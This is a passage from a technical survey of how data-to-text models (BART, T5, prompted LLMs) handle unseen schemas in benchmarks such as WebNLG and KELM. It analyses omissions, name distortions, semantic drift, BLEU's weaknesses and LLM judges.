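A much smaller test shows that a pretrained model can fail badly even when every field is familiar. *TempLM* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned BART on 1,090 restaurant descriptions from E2E, ten for each combination of fields. It then tested the model on 54 new records made from the well-known names of four fast-food chains, three places (Times Square, Central Park and Union Station) and three cuisines.

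On manual reading, 45 of the 54 outputs (83.3%) were unfaithful. BART often confused one field with another. Given a McDonald's in Central Park that serves Thai food near a Subway, it wrote that Central Park was a Thai restaurant. In another text, it wrote that a Russian restaurant near KFC was "called the Times Square". Sometimes it ignored the area in the record and put the restaurant in the city centre, as many training texts do. On the ordinary E2E test set, an automatic search for wrong values had found only about six errors in this model's output.

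This result contrasts with T5-Large's 90% accuracy on whole new categories, but the two models had very different training. WebNLG covers hundreds of properties and thousands of entities. The BART model had a few restaurant names and areas to learn from, and could do well on its test set without learning that whatever follows "name" is the name. When trained on all 42,000 E2E examples, BART made no errors of this kind on the ordinary test set, but the researchers published new-name results only for the model trained on 1,090. Their records also include somewhat unusual combinations, such as a McDonald's that serves Thai food. The 83% figure therefore describes a narrowly trained model on a hard test and should not be treated as a general rate for fine-tuned systems.

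### Test sets from Wikidata

The 2020 test set has graphs from DBpedia, like the training data, and crowdworkers wrote its texts following the same procedure. Nikiforovskaya and Gardent wanted test data that differed more, so they used KELM, a collection of Wikidata graphs paired with texts. KELM was built by using simple rules to match about six million Wikipedia sentences with Wikidata triples, fine-tuning T5 on these rough pairs, and then using it to generate texts for 15 million more graphs. Because a model wrote the texts, many don't match their graphs, and Nikiforovskaya and Gardent had to filter them heavily.

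They began with an automatic filter. A model trained on both graphs and text turned each graph and each text into a vector, and they kept a pair only if the two vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9 (1 would mean that they point in the same direction). They dropped graphs of more than six triples, which were rare and tended to have repetitive or unintelligible texts. The sampling kept the mix of properties found in KELM, so that common ones would not crowd out the rest. They then sorted the graphs by which of their elements were new to the WebNLG training and development data, and made two sets:

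- *KELM-E*, in which every property is familiar but some entities are new;
- *KELM-E+P*, in which both entities and properties are new, in varying proportions.

Reading 100 pairs showed that the text and graph still didn't match in about a third of them, so people had to check the rest. Crowdworkers answered yes or no to whether the text expressed everything in the graph, whether it added anything and whether it repeated itself, and they rated its fluency. About one applicant in ten passed the entry test, which left 14 annotators. Their checks cut KELM-E from 4,167 pairs to 2,126, and KELM-E+P from 3,800 to 1,312. The researchers say about two thirds of the pairs survived, but the counts work out to 51% and 35%.

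For Russian, they machine-translated the English texts and paid professional translators to correct them. They also made two Russian sets from the English WebNLG test data, one with the seven categories missing from the Russian training data and one with new entities from familiar categories.

All the models tested were fine-tuned on WebNLG. The four English models were T5-base, mT5 (a multilingual T5) in two sizes, and Control Prefixes, a T5-based system that steers the model with learned vectors and was among the best on WebNLG at the time. The five Russian models were mT5 in two sizes, two other multilingual models, and Interno, which builds on a T5 model pretrained only on Russian.

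Every model scored lower on the new data than on the original WebNLG test sets, English models by 5 to 20 BLEU points and Russian models by 31 to 45. The models pretrained for a single language lost the least. Scores were lower when both the entities and the properties were new than when only the entities were new, and lower on Wikidata graphs than on WebNLG graphs.

The researchers also split KELM-E+P by the share of new elements, in steps of ten percentage points from 50% upwards. BLEU mostly fell as the share grew, then rose for graphs with 90% to 100% new elements, probably because many of these graphs are small. In that group, 48% have a single triple, which accounts for about 173 of the 176 single-triple graphs in the whole set. A single-triple graph has only three elements, so it easily reaches 100%, and the model has no triples to combine and little to omit. Because graph size changes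 with the share of new elements, the earlier fall in BLEU isn't a clean measure of the effect of novelty either.

The smaller mT5 beat the larger one when the share of new elements was low, but the larger one did better when that share exceeded 70%. Nikiforovskaya and Gardent suggest that the smaller model had memorised how to express the familiar elements, which helps only when there are enough of them.

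### The missing Russian names

A follow-up test suggests that much of the Russian loss may come from missing Russian names rather than new domains. WebNLG's Russian data includes Russian names for many entities and properties, and the Interno system takes these names in its input. The new test sets don't have them. In *Fine-Tuning, Prompting and RAG for Knowledge Graph-to-Russian Text Generation*, Nikiforovskaya, Soto-Martinez and colleagues (2025) ran Interno on every set with and without Russian names, taking the names for the unseen sets from Wikidata. They also added NG500, a set of 472 new Wikidata graphs about subjects such as airlines, diseases and chemicals. Only three of its 50 properties occur in the WebNLG training data.

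| Test set | BLEU without names | BLEU with names |
|---|---|---|
| WebNLG, seen | 24.59 | 53.67 |
| WebNLG, new entities | 22.43 | 23.58 |
| WebNLG, new categories | 23.02 | 24.62 |
| KELM-E | 17.57 | 17.74 |
| KELM-E+P | 12.39 | 16.10 |
| NG500 | 14.93 | 14.75 |

Interno scored 29 points higher on seen WebNLG graphs than on unseen ones when the input included the entities' Russian names. Without those names, it scored about the same on both. Writing in Russian requires transliterating or translating every entity, and a model that does not have the Russian form will often get it wrong or copy the Latin letters.

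However, the fetched names hardly helped on unseen data. Wikidata had Russian names for only 12% to 56% of the entities and properties in the unseen test sets, so Interno still had to invent many. Removing the names from the seen test set is also an unfair test, because the developers had trained Interno to expect them. The result supports only the limited conclusion that a Russian BLEU drop of 31 to 45 points reflects both new facts and unknown spellings, and that the spellings may account for more of the drop on WebNLG graphs.

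There was also a real loss in faithfulness. Native speakers compared Interno's texts with those of two prompted systems and ranked Interno first for faithfulness on seen graphs but last on unseen ones.

### What a BLEU drop can show

A change of references can lower BLEU even if the model makes no more mistakes than before. The KELM references imitate Wikipedia sentences, while a model fine-tuned on WebNLG learns the style of crowdworkers. Each KELM graph also has only one reference, compared with an average of 2.89 in the English WebNLG test set, so a correct text has fewer chances to match.

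In KELM-E, 90% of the graphs have one triple with a familiar property, such as the redshift of a galaxy. This should be close to the easiest possible input, yet BLEU scores still dropped. Some of the drop may come from misspelled names or wrong numbers. But there are several good ways to state a galaxy's redshift and the reference contains only one, so BLEU may also have penalized correct sentences.

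Human ratings give a rough idea of which BLEU losses reflect real errors. T5-Large and Amazon AI's entry each lost about 11 BLEU points on unseen categories, with no clear drop in accuracy, coverage or relevance. DualEnc, ORANGE-NLG and NILC lost 27 to 40 points, and people found many more errors in their texts. The English losses on the KELM sets, 5 to 20 points, are mostly in the range where BLEU is a poor guide to factual accuracy. The Russian losses are large enough to suspect real errors, but names make them harder to interpret.

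Comparing two systems on the same test set is safer because the references are the same for both, but BLEU can still mislead. RALI's hand-written templates and UPC-POE, a neural entry, were about one BLEU point apart on the full 2020 test set (40.3 and 39.1), but their coverage ratings were 95.2 and 75.8. In the 2019 comparison, the Transformer pipeline beat the end-to-end Transformer by 33 BLEU points on unseen categories, but raters found its texts no better at expressing the data. Most of those texts had only one rater, but a quality difference as large as the BLEU gap suggests ought to have been visible. Across single texts in the 2020 evaluation, BLEU correlated at only 0.27 with coverage and 0.28 with relevance. BLEURT, a metric trained to imitate human ratings, reached 0.49 and 0.47.

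Reading the texts is the only sure way to tell a change in style from a new error. Nikiforovskaya and Gardent read the five lowest-scoring outputs of each model on each test set and found that even some of these were correct paraphrases of the reference.

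## Why does a new schema lead to wrong text?

Researchers have attributed errors on new domains to rare names, unclear property names, training texts that don't match their records, and the model's expectations about what usually goes together. Unfamiliar combinations of properties also contribute, as the tests with small training graphs showed. A new test set usually changes several of these factors at once, so experiments that change only one give the most useful evidence.

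### Names the network cannot write

A network trained from scratch picks each word from a fixed vocabulary taken from the training texts. If no training text mentions a restaurant called Cocum, the network cannot write that name. Developers had two main remedies.

The first, delexicalisation, hides the names from the network. Suppose the record describes Cocum, a coffee shop near The Rice Boat.

1. A program replaces "Cocum" with NAME and "The Rice Boat" with NEAR, and stores what each placeholder stands for. During training, it makes the same replacements in the human text.
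2. The network reads the record with its placeholders and writes "NAME is a coffee shop near NEAR".
3. The program puts the names back.

The network now needs only the word NAME, which is common in the training data. The slots in the 2019 pipeline work the same way. The difficulty is matching names between the record and the text. If the record has "Barack Obama" and the human text has "the former President of the United States", the program must identify them as the same person. Someone has to adapt the matching to each new dataset, which is a drawback for a method meant to help with new domains.

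The second remedy, copying, needs no such program. At each step, the network calculates a probability *p* of taking the next word from its vocabulary. It also distributes attention, a set of weights that add up to 1, over the words of the input. The probability of writing a word *w* is

P(w) = p × P_vocab(w) + (1 − p) × attention(w)

where attention(w) is the total weight on *w* in the input. "Cocum" is not in the vocabulary, so its first term is zero. If *p* is 0.2 and 90% of the attention is on "Cocum", the network writes it with a probability of 0.72. But if *p* is 0.9, that probability falls to 0.09, and a familiar name with a vocabulary probability of 0.6 reaches at least 0.54. Copying therefore works only if the network has learned when to copy.

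In *Handling Rare Items in Data-to-Text Generation*, Shimorina and Gardent (2018) trained the same kind of network with neither remedy, with each one alone, and with both. They used the usual splits of E2E and WebNLG and a harder split of each. In the harder E2E split, four restaurant names occurred only in the test data. In the harder WebNLG split, no test triple occurred in the training data, but its subject, property and object could each occur there in other triples. One judge checked 40 E2E and 44 WebNLG outputs per system. The table shows the percentage of input items that the text expressed correctly.

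| Remedy | E2E, usual split | E2E, new names | WebNLG, usual split | WebNLG, new triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 81.7 | 72.0 | 69.3 | 10.0 |
| Copying | 95.7 | 82.8 | 83.3 | 41.1 |
| Delexicalisation | 96.2 | 95.7 | 83.7 | 70.0 |
| Both | 96.8 | 94.1 | 87.0 | 76.7 |

Copying did about as well as delexicalisation on the usual splits, but much worse on the harder ones. When a restaurant name was unseen, the network usually wrote one that was frequent in training instead of copying it. For example, given the Cocum record, it wrote "Near The Rice Boat there is a coffee shop called Fitzbillies". Fitzbillies occurs in 2,371 training examples. This is probably because E2E has only 34 restaurant names, so the network rarely had to copy one during training.

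On the new WebNLG triples, the network with neither remedy often left out the subject. For a building with 50 floors, completed in 1988, it wrote about "the coach of the Democratic Party in the United States". The delexicalised network described the building correctly, but its overall score still fell by almost 14 points between the two WebNLG splits. The program could not match every WebNLG name, so some rare names stayed in the data. New names were therefore an important cause of error in these networks, but perhaps not the only one.

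T5 and BART build words from smaller pieces, so they can in principle spell any name, but they still misspell some. In one example from *Mind the Labels*, six versions of BART had to describe a triple about the Kalatungan Mountain Range and its highest peak, Mount Kalatungan. All six misspelled the name at least once, as "Kalatunan", "Kalatuna" or "Kalatunagan".

### Property names that leave the meaning open

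Even if a system gets every name right, it still has to work out how the two entities are related. A property called "parent" may mean that the subject is the parent of the object or the reverse. "Country" may be where a person was born or where a building stands, and the "occupant" of a stadium is its home team. Some labels are no help without a key, such as FG3A, which in the basketball dataset Rotowire is the number of three-point shots a player attempted.

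For *Mind the Labels*, Kasner, Konstas and Dušek built a dataset to test how well a model can describe a property from its label alone. It has 4,097 single triples with 1,522 properties from Wikidata, DBpedia and YAGO, another large knowledge graph. Crowdworkers wrote a sentence for each triple, and the researchers discarded the faulty ones. No property in the test set appears in the training data, and the researchers removed test properties whose labels were nearly synonymous with a training label. Each example has only one triple, so a model can't make mistakes in combining facts.

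They fine-tuned a small BART model and replaced the labels with a mask token in training, in testing or in both. In other versions, they added a short description of the property to the label or replaced the label with it. An entailment model then compared each output with the human sentence. The table gives its average probabilities for entailment and contradiction.

| Input to BART | Entailment | Contradiction |
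|---|---|---|
| Labels in training and testing | 91.9% | 3.5% |
| Labels only in testing | 82.6% | 5.9% |
| Labels only in training | 66.6% | 14.9% |
| No labels | 57.3% | 17.6% |
| Labels and descriptions | 91.9% | 3.5% |
| Descriptions instead of labels | 85.4% | 5.8% |

The model in the second row had no labels during fine-tuning, yet when given labels at test time, it scored 25 points higher on entailment than the model that never had them. It must have learned what the words in the labels mean during pretraining. This helps explain why pretraining reduced the losses on unseen WebNLG categories so much.

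The 91.9% is only slightly higher than the 91.2% scored by copying out the triple with spaces between its parts. A text that repeats an ambiguous label can pass this check without making clear what the label means. In a more demanding manual analysis, three experts marked the errors in 100 outputs from each of six models. The model trained with labels made 24 semantic errors, and the one trained without them made 78.

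The experts also marked 36 of the 100 inputs as ambiguous, because the label was unclear or the right wording depended on the entities. The model with labels made semantic errors on 12 of these (33%) and on 12 of the other 64 (19%). Unclear labels seem to increase the risk, though half of the errors occurred on inputs that the experts considered clear. A label can mislead a model. For example, given a triple that links the "General Motors Epsilon platform" to the Cadillac XTS through the property "vehicle", a BART model trained on WebNLG wrote that the platform "is a vehicle similar to the Cadillac XTS", when the car is actually built on the platform.

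Table-to-text experiments with unseen field names gave similar results. Liu, Wei and Wang (2019), in *Table-to-Text Natural Language Generation with Unseen Schemas*, trained a network on 50 to 500 Wikipedia tables, chosen so that over 80% of the field types in the test data were new. With 500 training tables, it scored 17.7 BLEU, compared with 23.7 when they sampled the tables without this restriction. They then replaced each unseen field's representation with that of the most similar field in a training table, so that "season" might be treated as "year". This raised the score to 21.0. But it also added about three points when the sampling was unrestricted, so the gain may not come only from handling new fields. The scores are also too low, and BLEU too crude, to establish whether the texts became more faithful. Replacing a field with a similar one could even change the meaning, for example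 if "player" took on the representation of "winner".

### Why descriptions helped so little

Adding a sentence to explain each property has brought only small gains, though it should reduce errors if unclear labels cause them. In *Mind the Labels*, descriptions added half a BLEU point and left the entailment score unchanged. The experts counted 24 semantic errors with descriptions, the same as without. (The appendix gives 41, but it seems to have swapped two rows, since only the lower figure fits the main text.) For the Kalatungan triple, the label was "highest", and the description explained that this meant the highest mountain of a range. The model that had this description still wrote that the range "is the highest mountain in the Kalatunan mountain range". The model without it correctly named the mount as the highest, apart from the spelling.

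In *Schema-Guided Natural Language Generation*, Du, Oraby and colleagues (2020) tested whether adding descriptions to the input improves a dialogue assistant's replies. Each record comes from a service, such as a particular hotel-booking app, with its own schema. The basic input contained only what the reply had to express. The richer input added the service's name, the user's aim, short descriptions of both and of each field, and a plain-English version of the content. The researchers compared three models: an ordinary encoder-decoder network, a variational one (CVAE, which adds random variation to its output) and GPT-2, a pretrained language model. The table gives each model's slot error rate with the basic input, then with the richer one.

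| Model | Known service | New service, known domain | New domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder | 7% → 12% | 23% → 28% | 27% → 27% |
| CVAE | 12% → 9% | 34% → 37% | 27% → 27% |
| GPT-2 | 5% → 4% | 31% → 29% | 48% → 58% |

On services that were not in the training data, the additions lowered the error rate in only one of six comparisons. The last column comes from a single alarm-clock service with ten test inputs, so a jump from 48% to 58% may mean little. However, BLEU rose in most cases.

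This measure was also a poor test of descriptions. The researchers had delexicalised the data, and their error rate counts placeholders that are missing, repeated or invented. A field's description should mainly help a model word the relation correctly, which a count of placeholders cannot detect. Human judges rated the meaning of outputs only for models trained on the richer input, so their ratings allow no comparison with models trained without it. The descriptions also contained mistakes. The flight service with the highest error rates, 46% to 74%, described the departure airport's name as its "number".

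Keymanesh, Benton and Dredze (2022), in *What Makes Data-to-Text Generation Hard for Pretrained Language Models?*, ran a similar test on DART. They separated out 271 test inputs whose properties were all absent from the training data and took descriptions from Wikidata and the dictionary database WordNet. On these inputs, descriptions changed BLEU as follows:

- T5-large, fine-tuned: from 43.5 to 43.8
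- GPT-2 XL with a tuned prompt (a short sequence of learned vectors before the input): from 29.9 to 31.4
- GPT-2 XL with three examples: from 23.7 to 21.3
- GPT-2 XL with no examples: from 13.9 to 8.1

Descriptions helped slightly when the researchers had trained part of the system to use them, and hurt when they were only added to the prompt. Keymanesh and colleagues suspect that the added text distracted GPT-2 from the entities. They report one large gain from descriptions, from 1.9 to 20.5, for GPT-2 with three examples on the tenth of the test set that needs the most rewording. But the 1.9 may be an error, because copying the input scores higher and GPT-2 did better on the same texts with no examples.

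Many properties had no description, because dictionaries have no entry for a column header such as "INTERMEDIATE_(SOUTH)_WINNERS". Many of those that did were probably clear already, so the inputs that most needed an explanation were the least likely to get one. In these three studies, short, automatically collected descriptions did little for models from 2022 or earlier. The studies provide much less evidence about careful documentation that specifies direction, units and permitted values.

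### Training texts that don't match their records

Fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the human text, including its mistakes. Many of E2E's human texts omit part of the record, so a model trained on them learns that it may skip attributes. If the human texts add facts that aren't in the record, the model can learn to do that too.

The cleaning of E2E shows how strong this effect can be. TGen has a component that generates several candidate texts and picks the one that best matches the record. Dušek and colleagues also tested TGen without this component to isolate the effect of the training data. Its slot error rate was 15.94% after training on the original data and 0.97% after training on the cleaned data. Correcting only the pairs with missing facts lowered the rate to 2.61%, while correcting only those with added facts lowered it to 13.09%. Cleaning the data reduced errors more than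 adding the component, which lowered the rate on the original data to 4.27%.

Cleaning also made the data more varied, raising the number of distinct training records from 4,862 to 8,362 even though there were fewer texts. Dušek and colleagues think that accuracy mattered more than variety, but they did not test the two separately. Cleaning did little for a second network, SC-LSTM, whose error rate fell only from 32% to 29%.

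Training data also affects hallucination. *Sticking to the Facts* (2019) gives an example from Wikipedia, where the reference text for a table about a man mentions the Bonanno crime family. This is true but not in the table, and the paper warns that such texts may encourage a model to write unsupported phrases. According to *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation* (2021), filtering out unreliable training examples lowered a standard network's hallucination rate from 4.20% to 0.74%. The researchers considered the drawbacks too great, and cite an earlier network that became more precise after training on the cleanest fifth of its data but expressed less of the content.

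All of these tests used records like those in the training data. A model that has learned to skip attributes will probably do the same on a new schema, but this is an inference. Noise also can't explain most of the losses on WebNLG, whose pairs are fairly clean.

### Completing the record from habit

A language model chooses each word partly from the input and partly from the words that usually follow one another. When the input gives little guidance, the usual word patterns can dominate. The BART model without labels, for example, had only the two entities to go on. For a triple linking the athlete Yousra Matine to Morocco, it wrote that she was born there, although the hidden property was the country she represents. It also wrote that a viaduct made of limestone "crosses Limestone". Its guess was acceptable in 22 of 100 cases. Only four outputs contained grammatical or lexical errors, so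 most of the wrong outputs were still fluent.

Networks without pretraining form such habits from their training set. Shimorina and Gardent gave one of these networks a single fact, that Diane Duane wrote *A Wizard of Mars*. It left out the author and wrote that the book "was written in the United States in 1995". Networks can also get used to stating a certain number of facts. Only 2.5% of E2E records have the minimum of three attributes, and most of the outputs with added facts came from these records. When the researchers tried records with two attributes, all eight of their E2E models tended to write about three or four.

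Pretraining gives a model far more of these expectations. They are usually correct for real people and places, which helps when the record agrees with them. Axelsson and Skantze (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Natural Language Generation from Knowledge Graphs*, found that the quality of ChatGPT's texts depended significantly on what it already knew about the data. A new schema makes this dependence riskier because the model has to fill in more when a label is unclear.

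### Which causes still matter for prompted models

The experiments on names, labels and noise mostly used systems that developers now rarely choose for a new domain. Priyanka and colleagues provide some evidence on current ones. They compared texts for 110 WebNLG graphs from fine-tuned T5-large and from Nemotron-3-Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model that they prompted with three examples. One researcher annotated the texts, and a second reviewed the disputed cases. Ten of T5's texts contained a corrupted name or value, or a wrong or reversed relation, while none of Nemotron's did. With only 110 graphs, Nemotron's true rate of these errors could still be as high as about 3%.

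Nemotron made faithfulness errors in nine texts, and all of these errors were unsupported elaborations. T5 made this kind of error in three texts. Difficulty with names has therefore become much less important, but models still tend to add plausible content. Unclear labels may also still mislead current models. For example, some outputs turned "club" into "plays for", but the label could also mean that someone coaches the team.

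It is harder to tell why the prompted models make fewer serious errors. They are much larger than T5, and they have not been fine-tuned on pairs that might teach them to omit facts. One result suggests a newer base model is not enough. The researchers also fine-tuned T5-Gemma2, an encoder-decoder built from Google's Gemma 3, on WebNLG. The stricter of their two LLM judges found faithfulness errors in 23% of its texts, compared with 17.5% for T5-large and 4.5% to 9.7% for the four prompted models. But T5-Gemma2 is far smaller than most of the prompted models, so the comparison does not separate the effects of size and fine-tuning. Because WebNLG's property names were edited, its results probably understate the problems that labels cause.

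## Which errors dominate: omission, hallucination or drift in meaning?

The most common error depends on the system and on what it has to describe. Fine-tuned models mostly leave facts out and corrupt names, especially on large or unfamiliar graphs. Prompted models make far fewer of these errors, and in one hand-checked sample a prompted model mostly added plausible details. Studies are hard to compare because researchers label the same mistake in different ways, and they use the most labels for semantic drift.

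### The names for semantic drift

Semantic drift, a change in the meaning of an input fact, may widen a relation, reverse it or move it to another topic. Annotators have recorded such errors under at least four labels:

| Label | Used by | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Property understanding | Nikiforovskaya and Gardent | "instance of" becomes "is a part of" |
| Topic change | Nikiforovskaya and Gardent | a building "was born on" a date |
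| Contradiction | Priyanka and colleagues | a novel becomes the author of its writer |
| Unsupported elaboration | Priyanka and colleagues | "club" becomes "plays for" |

Nikiforovskaya and Gardent separate property understanding from topic change by asking whether the wording could ever be right for the property. "Is a part of" never correctly expresses "instance of". "Was born on" is right for a person but wrong for a building, so an annotator must also check the entities to spot the error.

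The label "unsupported elaboration" covers both hallucination and drift. One example that Priyanka and colleagues gave their LLM judges is a text stating that a novel is published in English, when the graph gives only its country and an ethnic group that lives there. This is a hallucination, because no triple mentions a language. "Plays for" is drift, because it expresses a triple but adds meaning that the word "club" doesn't support. The researchers don't say how many of their elaborations were of each type, so some of the errors they count as additions may be drift.

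*When Less is More* (2026) tests models that compress a text and then reconstruct it. It uses the term in almost the same sense, for output that stays fluent and on topic but distorts how things are related. Models with more than three to four billion parameters were worse at preserving these relations, even though their BLEU scores kept rising.

In research on long texts, "semantic drift" instead means that accuracy declines as a text goes on. Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024), in *Know When To Stop*, asked language models for biographies of 500 people and checked each fact. They then found the point in each biography that best separated correct facts from incorrect ones. Their score averages the share of correct facts before that point and the share of incorrect facts after it, so a biography with all its correct facts first scores 1. Llama 2 70B averaged 0.78. Even a random order can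 score above 0.5, because the method picks the best split, but the researchers compared the biographies with shuffled versions and found a significant pattern in more than 40% of them. In 37% of the biographies, the split came within the first tenth of the facts.

*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) reports a similar decline when a prompt asks for several facts at once, with accuracy falling steadily from the first request to the last. In both experiments, the models answered from memory rather than from a record. WebNLG texts are also only a few sentences long, so they are unlikely to show much of this decline, but it could matter for long reports.

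### Errors in the lowest-scoring texts

Nikiforovskaya and Gardent made the most detailed classification of errors on unseen graphs. They took three error types from earlier evaluations and added six labels of their own:

- *Addition*: the text contains information that is not in the graph.
- *Omission*: the text lacks information that is in the graph.
- *Repetition*: the text repeats something unnecessarily.
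- *Entity distortion*: a name or number is partly wrong.
- *Property understanding*: the wording of a property is wrong.
- *Topic change*: the wording would suit a different kind of entity.
- *Complex text*: the text has no additions or omissions but is needlessly clumsy, such as "Peter Slater (ornithologist) is a human and speaks, writes or signs in English."
- *Garbage*: the output is a string of unrelated words or symbols.
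- *Good*: the text is a correct paraphrase with a low BLEU score.

A text can have several labels. A misunderstood property often counts as an omission too, because the text fails to express that triple. Adding the shares of omission and drift would therefore count some errors twice.

For each model and test set, the two researchers picked the five outputs with the lowest BLEU scores, which gave 120 English and 200 Russian texts. One of them, a native Russian speaker, labelled all 320, so there is no measure of agreement between annotators.

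Topic change was more frequent on KELM-E+P, the Wikidata graphs with new entities and properties, and on the Russian test set of unfamiliar categories. The researchers conclude that models fail to adapt the wording of a property to the subject. The comparison probably includes no familiar graphs, because the 320 texts come from six English and eight Russian test sets, which matches the number of new benchmarks if KELM-E+P counts as five sets, one for each band of novelty. If so, topic change is more common when properties or whole categories are new than when only the entities are. This makes sense, since wording learned from known galaxies still suits a new galaxy but may not suit a subject from a new category.

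Error rates were much higher in Russian. Many Russian names were mistranslated or written in the wrong script or a mixture of scripts, while the distortions of names in English were mostly misspellings and wrong numbers. The two systems with more specialised designs, Interno and Control Prefixes, made fewer errors than the ordinary fine-tuned models.

Selecting the texts with the lowest BLEU scores inflates every error rate, because the sample contains each model's worst texts rather than typical ones. It also changes the mix of errors. BLEU falls furthest when many words differ from the reference, as in a garbled output or a text full of misspelled names. An error in a single word, such as San Diego for San Antonio, can leave the score above 80, so small additions and reversed relations are probably underrepresented.

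The test sets also differ in size, so five texts are the worst 0.2% of the 2,126 in KELM-E but the worst 3% of the 146 in the smallest band of KELM-E+P. The annotation is good evidence that topic change happens on new schemas, but it can't show how often.

### Omitted and distorted names on seen and unseen graphs

Faille, Gatt and Gardent (2024), in *Probing Omissions and Distortions in Transformer-based RDF-to-Text Models*, come closest to counting one system's errors on both familiar and unfamiliar data. They fine-tuned BART on WebNLG and had it describe 6,000 KELM graphs and every WebNLG graph, including the training graphs. They gave BART each graph's triples in several orders and kept all the different texts, 71,644 in total.

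A program searched each text for the names and values in its graph and flagged the text if one seemed to be missing. Three students then checked 12,886 of the flagged texts and marked each entity as mentioned, omitted or distorted. In one example, the graph describes Nurhan Atasoy, winner of the State Award for Superior Achievement. BART changed the winner's name to "Guran Ataturk" and the award to "Superior Excellence", and left out Turkey as a place of residence.

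| | WebNLG training | WebNLG development | WebNLG test | KELM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All texts | 35,373 | 4,534 | 6,367 | 25,370 |
| Flagged by the program | 16% | 15% | 54% | 93% |
| Checked texts with an omitted entity | 23% | 26% | 62% | 81% |
| Checked texts with a distorted entity | 13% | 15% | 74% | 97% |

The last two rows overstate the error rates, since the students read only texts already flagged as looking wrong. But they read every flagged WebNLG text, so we can calculate minimum rates for WebNLG as a whole. At least 3.6% of the training texts omitted an entity and at least 2.0% distorted one. On the test set, the minimums were 34% and 40%. If the checked KELM texts are typical of the flagged ones, about three quarters of all KELM texts had an omission and nine in ten had a distortion.

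BART was not trained on the development graphs, but they closely resemble its training data, and the minimum rates on them were almost the same as on the training graphs (3.7% and 2.1%). The rise on the test set therefore seems to come from its new names and categories and not simply from graphs that BART hadn't been trained on. Omissions were nearly twice as common as distortions on familiar data, but less common than distortions on the test set and KELM.

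These rates are too high to apply to other fine-tuned systems. Faille and colleagues put no markers between the parts of a triple, and their method gives extra weight to large graphs and to graphs whose text changes when the triples are reordered. The KELM sample has 1,000 graphs of each size from one to six triples, so it is also harder than a typical test set. The students checked only names and values, so a building that "was born" would pass if its name and date were right.

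Faille and colleagues also looked for the point where the information gets lost. BART left out largely the same entities under four different methods of choosing the next word. They then trained a small classifier to predict from the encoder's output alone whether the text would omit an entity. Its balanced accuracy was 77%, compared with 50% for guessing, and fell to 49% when they replaced the encoder's weights with random ones. The representation of the graph therefore already differs before BART starts writing, so omissions in this model don't come only from how it chooses words. Classifiers trained on omissions did poorly on distortions and vice versa, which suggests that the two errors have different causes.

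### A fine-tuned and a prompted model on the same graphs

The most detailed evidence on a prompted model comes from Priyanka and colleagues, who compared fine-tuned T5-large with Nemotron-3-Ultra on 110 WebNLG graphs. An annotator answered three yes/no questions about each text's faithfulness and listed any missing triples. A second researcher then reviewed every error found and every text that an LLM judge had flagged but the annotator had passed.

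| Texts out of 110 | T5-large | Nemotron-3-Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful | 14 | 9 |
| Corrupted name or value, or wrong relation | 10 | 0 |
| Unsupported elaboration | 3 | 9 |
| At least one missing triple | 11 | 1 |

(For T5, the two kinds of unfaithful text add up to 13, and the paper doesn't explain the remaining one.)

The models' total numbers of unfaithful texts are too close to separate them. A sign test, which counts only the graphs where one model made an error and the other did not, gave p = 0.36. The same test gave p = 0.002 for corrupted names and wrong relations and p < 0.01 for omissions, so those two differences are very unlikely to be due to chance.

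It is less certain that Nemotron elaborates more often than T5, since p lies between 0.03 and 0.15 depending on how many graphs led both models to elaborate. The sample does show that Nemotron avoided T5's serious errors. Comparing the two systems by counting unfaithful texts would miss this difference in severity. Misstating someone's name or reversing a relation is usually worse than adding a plausible detail, although an added detail is harder for a reader to notice.

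### How the mix changes with graph size

Priyanka and colleagues also ran two LLM judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, on all 1,862 graphs of the 2017 WebNLG test set. The table gives the percentage of texts in which DeepSeek, the stricter judge, found an error.

| Triples | Graphs | T5-large, unfaithful | T5-large, missing triple | Nemotron, unfaithful | Nemotron, missing triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
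| 1 | 454 | 4.6 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 349 | 12.6 | 5.4 | 8.0 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 386 | 21.5 | 13.2 | 10.6 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 363 | 23.7 | 22.3 | 11.3 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 265 | 30.9 | 34.3 | 12.5 | 6.8 |
| 6 or 7 | 45 | 22.2 | 28.9 | 8.9 | 6.7 |

With one triple, T5 was about five times as likely to write something unfaithful as to omit the fact, but with five triples omissions were slightly more common. Larger graphs offer more chances for error, but this explains only part of the rise in errors. If T5 had the same 0.9% risk of omitting each fact at every graph size, about 4% of texts on five-triple graphs would omit something, but 34% do. The same calculation predicts that 21% would be unfaithful, compared with 31% in the table. T5's omissions therefore seem to come mainly from having to fit several facts into one text, while many of its other errors seem to occur in handling individual facts.

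If Nemotron's risk of error per fact were constant, 12.3% of its five-triple texts would be unfaithful, close to the 12.5% the judge reported. Combining facts does not seem to raise that risk, at least by this judge's standard.

The drop in T5's error rates at six or seven triples may be misleading. There are only 45 such graphs, and they all come from categories in the training data. The share of unfaithful texts kept rising for the other fine-tuned model, T5-Gemma2, reaching 56%. GPT-5 mini's share also rose, from 3.7% on single triples to 20% on the largest graphs, though that 20% is only nine texts.

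### The additions that LLM judges miss

The size table relies on the judges, so their accuracy matters. Priyanka and colleagues checked them against the 110 annotated graphs:

| Error | Texts with the error (human) | DeepSeek: flagged, correct | GLM: flagged, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large, unfaithful | 14 | 21, 11 | 14, 11 |
| T5-large, missing triple | 11 | 16, 10 | 13, 9 |
| Nemotron, unfaithful | 9 | 6, 1 | 2, 0 |
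| Nemotron, missing triple | 1 | 2, 1 | 1, 1 |

The judges named the same missing triples as the annotator. Most of the other triples they flagged as missing were in the text but expressed wrongly or without a qualifier, so the omission rates in the size table are probably a little high. DeepSeek also found all ten of T5's corrupted names and wrong relations, and GLM found eight.

The judges flagged only one of the twelve elaborations in the sample, of which Nemotron wrote nine and T5 three. On the full test set, they caught some relations that were worded too strongly. They may have missed elaborations because they had learned many of the same facts and associations as the model that wrote the text, which would make a likely addition seem supported. Priyanka and colleagues did not test this explanation.

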